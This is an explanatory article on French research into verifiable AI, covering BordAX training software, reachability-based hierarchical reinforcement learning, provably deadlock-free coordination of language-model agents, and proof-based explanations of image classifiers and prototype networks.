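*BordAX* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) describes LaBRI's software for this research. The software trains neural networks, decision trees and Boolean functions with the same algorithms, so that researchers can compare them under equal conditions. Training by small adjustments doesn't suit the yes-or-no tests in decision trees, so BordAX represents the trees in a form that can change gradually. In the published speed benchmark, 51,200 training steps on the pole-balancing task took 3.7 seconds, compared with 10.4 seconds using Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library. The paper does not compare how well the different kinds of policy perform, and it contains no proofs about them, but the software makes it easier to produce systems that someone could check. Fijalkow presented BordAX at the SAIF Days, although the paper does not acknowledge a SAIF grant.

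LIX's work on hierarchical reinforcement learning does include proofs. A hierarchical system splits a long task between levels: a high-level policy chooses a goal, such as a region to reach, and a low-level policy chooses the actions to get there. Zadem, Mover and Nguyen (2024), in *Reconciling Spatial and Temporal Abstractions for Goal Representation*, group states into regions according to what the system can reach from them. *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Reachability Analysis* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, gives the exact condition. Let R_k(G, G′) be the set of states the system reaches after k steps if it starts anywhere in region G and heads for region G′. Then for every pair of regions,

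R_k(G, G′) ⊆ G′ or R_k(G, G′) ∩ G′ = ∅.

The condition is that either every starting point in region G leads into region G′, or none does. Suppose a robot has k steps to get from one room to the next, and succeeds if it starts near the door but fails if it starts in the far corner. Treating the first room as a single region breaks the condition, so the method splits it. The method starts with coarse regions and refines them in this way while the policies are still learning.

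The 2024 algorithm, STAR, has three layers and groups both states and stretches of time. According to *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024), it finds suitable regions after finitely many splits, and the resulting policy falls short of the best one by no more than a bounded amount. These guarantees are about learning, so if the reward doesn't penalise falling down the stairs, a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward may still let the robot fall. Whether a region is suitable also depends on the current low-level policy, so a suitable region may stop being so when that policy changes.

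### Coordinating language-model agents

Language models are far too large for today's verifiers. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) prove properties of the messages between models without verifying the models themselves. SAIF partly funded the work.

In one of their examples, two agents read a patient's notes and judge whether a diagnosis such as sepsis applies. The agents, A and B, exchange verdicts and reasons until they agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds. If a programmer writes each agent's program separately, A might detect the agreement and stop while B waits forever for another message. This is a deadlock, and testing can easily miss it.

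Bollig and colleagues have the designer write one workflow for the whole system, including who makes each decision. Their software then derives a program for each agent. For the loop in the diagnosis example, slightly simplified, it works like this:

| Workflow | A's program | B's program |
|---|---|---|
| A decides whether to start another round | Decide, then send the decision to B | Wait for A's decision |
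| A sends its verdict and reason to B | Send | Receive |
| B sends its verdict and reason to A | Receive | Send |
| Both reconsider | Call the language model | Call the language model |
| B sends its new verdict to A | Receive | Send |

The software adds the message in the first row, which is not in the designer's workflow, because B could not otherwise know whether A had decided to continue.

The central theorem is that the derived programs, once these extra messages are removed, have exactly the complete runs that the workflow allows. A corollary is that the programs cannot deadlock, because every partial run can be extended to a complete one. Both results hold for any workflow in the language where each message has the number and types of items its receiver expects, so nobody has to prove them again for each new system. The proofs have been checked in Lean, a proof checker. A designer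 can also require a person's approval before an agent takes a particular action, and the derived programs keep that order.

The proof doesn't guarantee that the diagnosis is correct. Both agents may make the same mistake and agree at once, or give reasons unrelated to the notes. The proof treats each call to a language model as a black box and assumes that it returns something of the right type. In practice a call may never return, and the researchers leave timeouts for future work. The proof also assumes that loops end, which in the diagnosis example depends on the code that counts the rounds. The theorems are about the workflow language, so a bug in ZipperGen, the Python software that implements it, could still cause a deadlock.

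A small experiment with ZipperGen shows that agents can coordinate correctly and still return a wrong answer. The researchers asked six language models, all several generations old by late 2026, to write workflows in which three agents would share the calculation of (2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3/(3 − x). Each model had ten runs, half with x = 2 and half with x = 3, and up to eight attempts per run to write a valid workflow, meaning one that passed the software's checks. When x = 3 the formula divides by zero, and the instructions were to return 0 for the whole expression. Three of the models never produced a valid workflow. The other three produced 28, all of which ran to completion, but six gave the wrong number. GPT-4.1, the only model whose workflows all passed at the first attempt, wrote four of those six. The faulty workflows replaced only the division with 0, so the agents exchanged their messages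 correctly but returned −10.

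## Explaining a network's decisions with proofs

The usual way to explain an image classifier's decision is to highlight the pixels that mattered most. Attribution methods do this by giving every pixel a score, for example based on how strongly the output reacts to a small change in that pixel, and showing the scores as a heat map. Most of these methods are heuristics, and according to *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), there is no rigorous guarantee that the scores reflect what the network does. Comparing the methods by experiment is also difficult, because existing metrics for the stability, correctness and plausibility of explanations do not always agree, as Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023) found.

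The highlighted pixels may not determine the network's decision, because another image could share all of them and still get a different answer. SAIF's researchers therefore look for a set of features together with a proof that those features are enough to determine the decision.

### Abductive explanations

Let f(v) be the network's decision on an input v, and let R(v) be the range of inputs that the guarantee should cover. A set E of features is sufficient if

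xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in E ⇒ f(x) = f(v), for every x in R(v).

An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set, meaning that removing any feature from it would break the condition. R(v) can contain every possible input or only those within a distance ε of v. With a distance limit, the condition is local robustness in which only the features outside E may change, so an ordinary verifier can check it.

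The basic procedure starts with every feature fixed. It frees one feature and uses the verifier to check whether the decision can now change. If it can, the procedure fixes the feature again; otherwise the feature stays free. The procedure then moves on to the next feature. One pass is enough, because a feature that was unsafe to free earlier would also be unsafe later, when more of the others are free.

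Take a classifier with three inputs a, b and c, each 0 or 1, that answers "yes" when 3a + 2b + c > 2.5. For the input (1, 1, 1), the total is 6. If we free a first, letting it be 0 or 1, the total can fall to 3, which still gives "yes", so a stays free. Freeing b as well could lower the total to 1, so b must stay fixed. Freeing c along with a could lower it to 2, so c must stay fixed too. The explanation is therefore {b, c}.

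If we free c first instead, the total can fall to 5, and then to 3 when b is also free. Only freeing a would change the answer, so the explanation is {a}. Both explanations are minimal, although one is twice the size of the other. The user sees one or the other depending on the order of the queries.

Attribution scores can't replace this check. A method that scores each input by its weight gives a, b and c scores of 3, 2 and 1. Raising the threshold from 2.5 to 3.5 wouldn't change these scores, but a alone would no longer guarantee a "yes".

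Verifiers sometimes run out of time and return "unknown". Suppose this happens in the second run, when the procedure reaches b after c. It has no proof that b is safe to free, so it fixes b. It then has to fix a as well, because freeing a and c could bring the total down to 2. The result, {a, b}, is larger than necessary but still sufficient, since the verifier has proved that the free features can't change the decision.

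### Making the queries cheaper

Explaining a network's decision on an image of 28 by 28 pixels takes 784 queries. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, one explanation could take 13 hours. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) presents FaVeX, an algorithm that reduces this time. SAIF partly funded the work.

FaVeX first tries to free many pixels with one query. It starts with the whole image, which usually fails, then halves the set and tries each half. VeriX+, an earlier program, also used this binary search. Once the search reaches a single pixel that the verifier can't free, further large batches of harmless pixels are unlikely, so FaVeX tries the remaining pixels one at a time.

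Consecutive queries often differ by only one pixel, so FaVeX reuses work from one query in the next. It saves the cases into which branch and bound split the previous problem and starts the next query from them. When it looks for an input that changes the decision, it starts from the point that came closest in the previous query and varies only the newly freed pixels.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban tested FaVeX on networks with 20 to about 230,000 ReLUs, using handwritten digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10 photographs. On a network with 100 ReLUs, an explanation for a photograph took 468 seconds with one query per pixel, 198 seconds with binary search and 14 seconds with FaVeX. The biggest gain over binary search was on traffic signs, where FaVeX was 16 times as fast, compared with about three times as fast on digits.

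The explanations stayed practically the same size because all three methods went through the pixels in the same order. Changing the order affects their size far more. For traffic signs and a network with 20 ReLUs, explanations averaged 737 pixels with the original VeriX software's order and 352 with FaVeX's. FaVeX estimates how much each pixel alone could weaken the prediction, then tries the pixels with the least effect first. VeriX+ uses a similar order, with similar results.

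On the larger networks, the ordinary procedure found no input that changed the decision, so every pixel in those explanations was there because its query had timed out. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban therefore defined a "verifier-optimal explanation", in which a pixel whose query times out goes on a list of unknowns and stays free during later queries. Having more pixels free makes it easier to find a change that flips the decision, and finding one ends the query early.

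The table compares the two definitions, both computed with FaVeX. The last column also gives the number of pixels for which the verifier found such a change.

| Network and images | Ordinary: pixels, time | Verifier-optimal: pixels (with a change found), time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, digits | 248, 45 min | 255 (160), 10 min |
| 3 layers, photographs | 461, 150 min | 462 (210), 19 min |
| 7 layers, digits | 452, 239 min | 457 (207), 74 min |
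| 7 layers, photographs | 731, 425 min | 733 (467), 109 min |

Most of the time saved here is due to the new definition. Under that definition, using FaVeX instead of one query per pixel cut the time on the seven-layer network from 133 to 74 minutes for digits, but only from 114 to 109 minutes for photographs. The seven-layer results are averages over just three images.

A drawback of the new definition is that a pixel for which the verifier found a change isn't always indispensable, because the change may rely on the unknown pixels. In the paper's introductory example, a small classifier for breast cancer data, the verifier timed out on feature 7. With feature 7 fixed, it proved that feature 8 was safe to free, but with feature 7 free it found a change, so feature 8 ended up in the explanation. Feature 8 is superfluous because the explanation also includes feature 7.

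Single pixels are also hard for a person to interpret. Some researchers group neighbouring pixels into bundles and free or fix each bundle as a whole. Others, including VeriX's developers, keep explanations small by limiting how far the free pixels may change. According to Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L₂*, *A dive into formal explainable attributions for image classification* (Doncenco, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, 2025) combined the two ideas. Dividing a 784-pixel image into squares of 16 pixels, for example, reduces the number of queries from 784 to 49. But if a single pixel in a square matters, the whole square has to stay in the explanation. The combined method also still depends on computationally demanding calls to a solver.

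### Explaining by resemblance

A prototype-based network explains its decisions in larger units than pixels. It compares parts of a new image with prototypes, which are parts of training images that it has learned to treat as typical of a class. The network first converts the image into a grid of patches, each represented by a list of numbers. For each prototype, it finds the most similar patch and records the similarity as the prototype's activation. Each class's score is a weighted sum of these activations.

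CaBRNet is an open-source library for developing and evaluating networks of this kind, and SAIF lists it among its publications. Work on it had already begun when Chihani presented the CEA's tasks in 2023. Researchers at CEA-List later used it to train the networks in both their studies of proved explanations.

ProtoPNet, the original design, explains a decision by showing the prototypes with the highest activations. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, show with an invented example why this can mislead. A network tells emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes:

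| Prototype | Weight: emperor | Weight: royal | Activation, image 1 | Activation, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The first image scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. If the network shows only its top prototype, the explanation is that the bird has a royal penguin's beak. The same explanation fits the second image, which scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal.

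To fix this, Soria, Chihani and colleagues apply the abductive definition to activations instead of pixels. Because the explanation shows the prototypes with the highest activations, every other activation can be no higher than the lowest one shown. Their algorithm adds prototypes from the highest activation down until these limits rule out every other class.

In the penguin example, two prototypes are enough. Once we know that the royal's beak has activation 8 and the emperor's neck patch has 3, none of the others can exceed 3. The worst case for royal sets the emperor's beak and the black back to 3 and the royal's crest to 0. Royal still scores 95, against 81 for emperor. The emperor's neck patch completes the proof, even though it is evidence for the wrong class, because its low activation limits all the others.

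Proved explanations of real networks need many more prototypes. Soria, Chihani and colleagues trained one network for each of seven image collections, starting with ten prototypes per class. On average, a proved explanation needed 9 prototypes for handwritten digits, 25 for cars, 239 for birds and 897 for CIFAR-100, whose network started with 1,000. They conclude that nearly all explanations in the original style, which show ten prototypes, are misleading for these networks.

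That conclusion is a little too strong, because an average above ten doesn't mean that nearly every image needs more than ten, especially for cars, where correctly classified images needed 12 on average. The algorithm also considers every combination of activations within the limits, including some that no image could produce, so a shorter explanation might be sufficient even though the algorithm can't prove it.

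A more detailed version uses the distances between prototypes, which are known in advance. If a patch is at distance 1 from prototype A, and A is at distance 5 from prototype B, the patch must be between 4 and 6 away from B. One measurement therefore limits the patch's similarity to every other prototype. Each explanation is a set of pairs of one patch and one prototype. On CIFAR-10, explanations needed 9 pairs on average, compared with 41 prototypes for the simpler method, but on bird images they needed more than 10,000 pairs.

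### How useful the explanations are

An explanation with hundreds of parts is hard to read. For the seven-layer digit network, the average explanation contains 457 of the 784 pixels, or 58% of the image. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban say that their explanations are hierarchical, so a reader can concentrate on the pixels for which the verifier found a change. In one of their examples, these pixels cover a small part of the image and suggest how the digit could turn into another. This smaller set is more helpful to a reader, but the proof of sufficiency still needs the full set.

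Soria, Chihani and colleagues concede that their explanations are arguably too large for people to interpret. They attribute the size to the networks and present it as a finding about a design that its supporters call interpretable. *Beyond L₂*, in which Soria, Grastien and colleagues extend the method to other prototype-based networks, provides some support for this. On the bird images, the average proved explanation needed 314 prototypes for ProtoPNet and only 18 for PIP-Net, with similar accuracy (84% and 83%). In PIP-Net, most prototypes have no influence on most classes, which leaves fewer ways for another class to win. The detailed methods based on distances or angles still ran out of time on the bird images for two of the five designs.

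An explanation's size also matters legally. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems a right to "clear and meaningful" explanations. Most people would not find a list of several hundred pixels clear, even though it would be correct. Soria and Chihani (2025) present proved explanations as a step towards complying with the Act.

The range of inputs also limits how useful the proof is. In the three-input example, suppose each input can take any value within 0.5 of its original value of 1. The total can't fall below 3, so nothing has to be fixed and the explanation is empty. A small ε therefore makes explanations shorter partly because they cover fewer inputs. Explanations in terms of prototypes need no ε and cover every image whose activations fit the stated limits, but the activations may not mean what a person thinks. Labels such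 as "royal's beak" only help readers follow the example, and a real network provides just a patch of a training image.

The guarantee also depends on the software. In *Trustable Explainable AI*, Marques-Silva argues that logic-based methods guarantee rigour where other methods can give wrong results. But in 2025, Marques-Silva and three colleagues reported bugs in PyXAI, a tool that computes logic-based explanations. One bug involved the tool's rule for breaking ties, according to CRIL, a French computer science laboratory.

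A proved explanation doesn't show that the decision is right, since wrong decisions also have sufficient sets of features. Soria, Chihani and colleagues suggest that a large explanation could still be a sign of a wrong decision. For cars, the simpler method needed 12 prototypes on average when the network was right and 141 when it was wrong. For birds, the method based on distances needed 671 pairs for correct decisions and all 98,000 for wrong ones.
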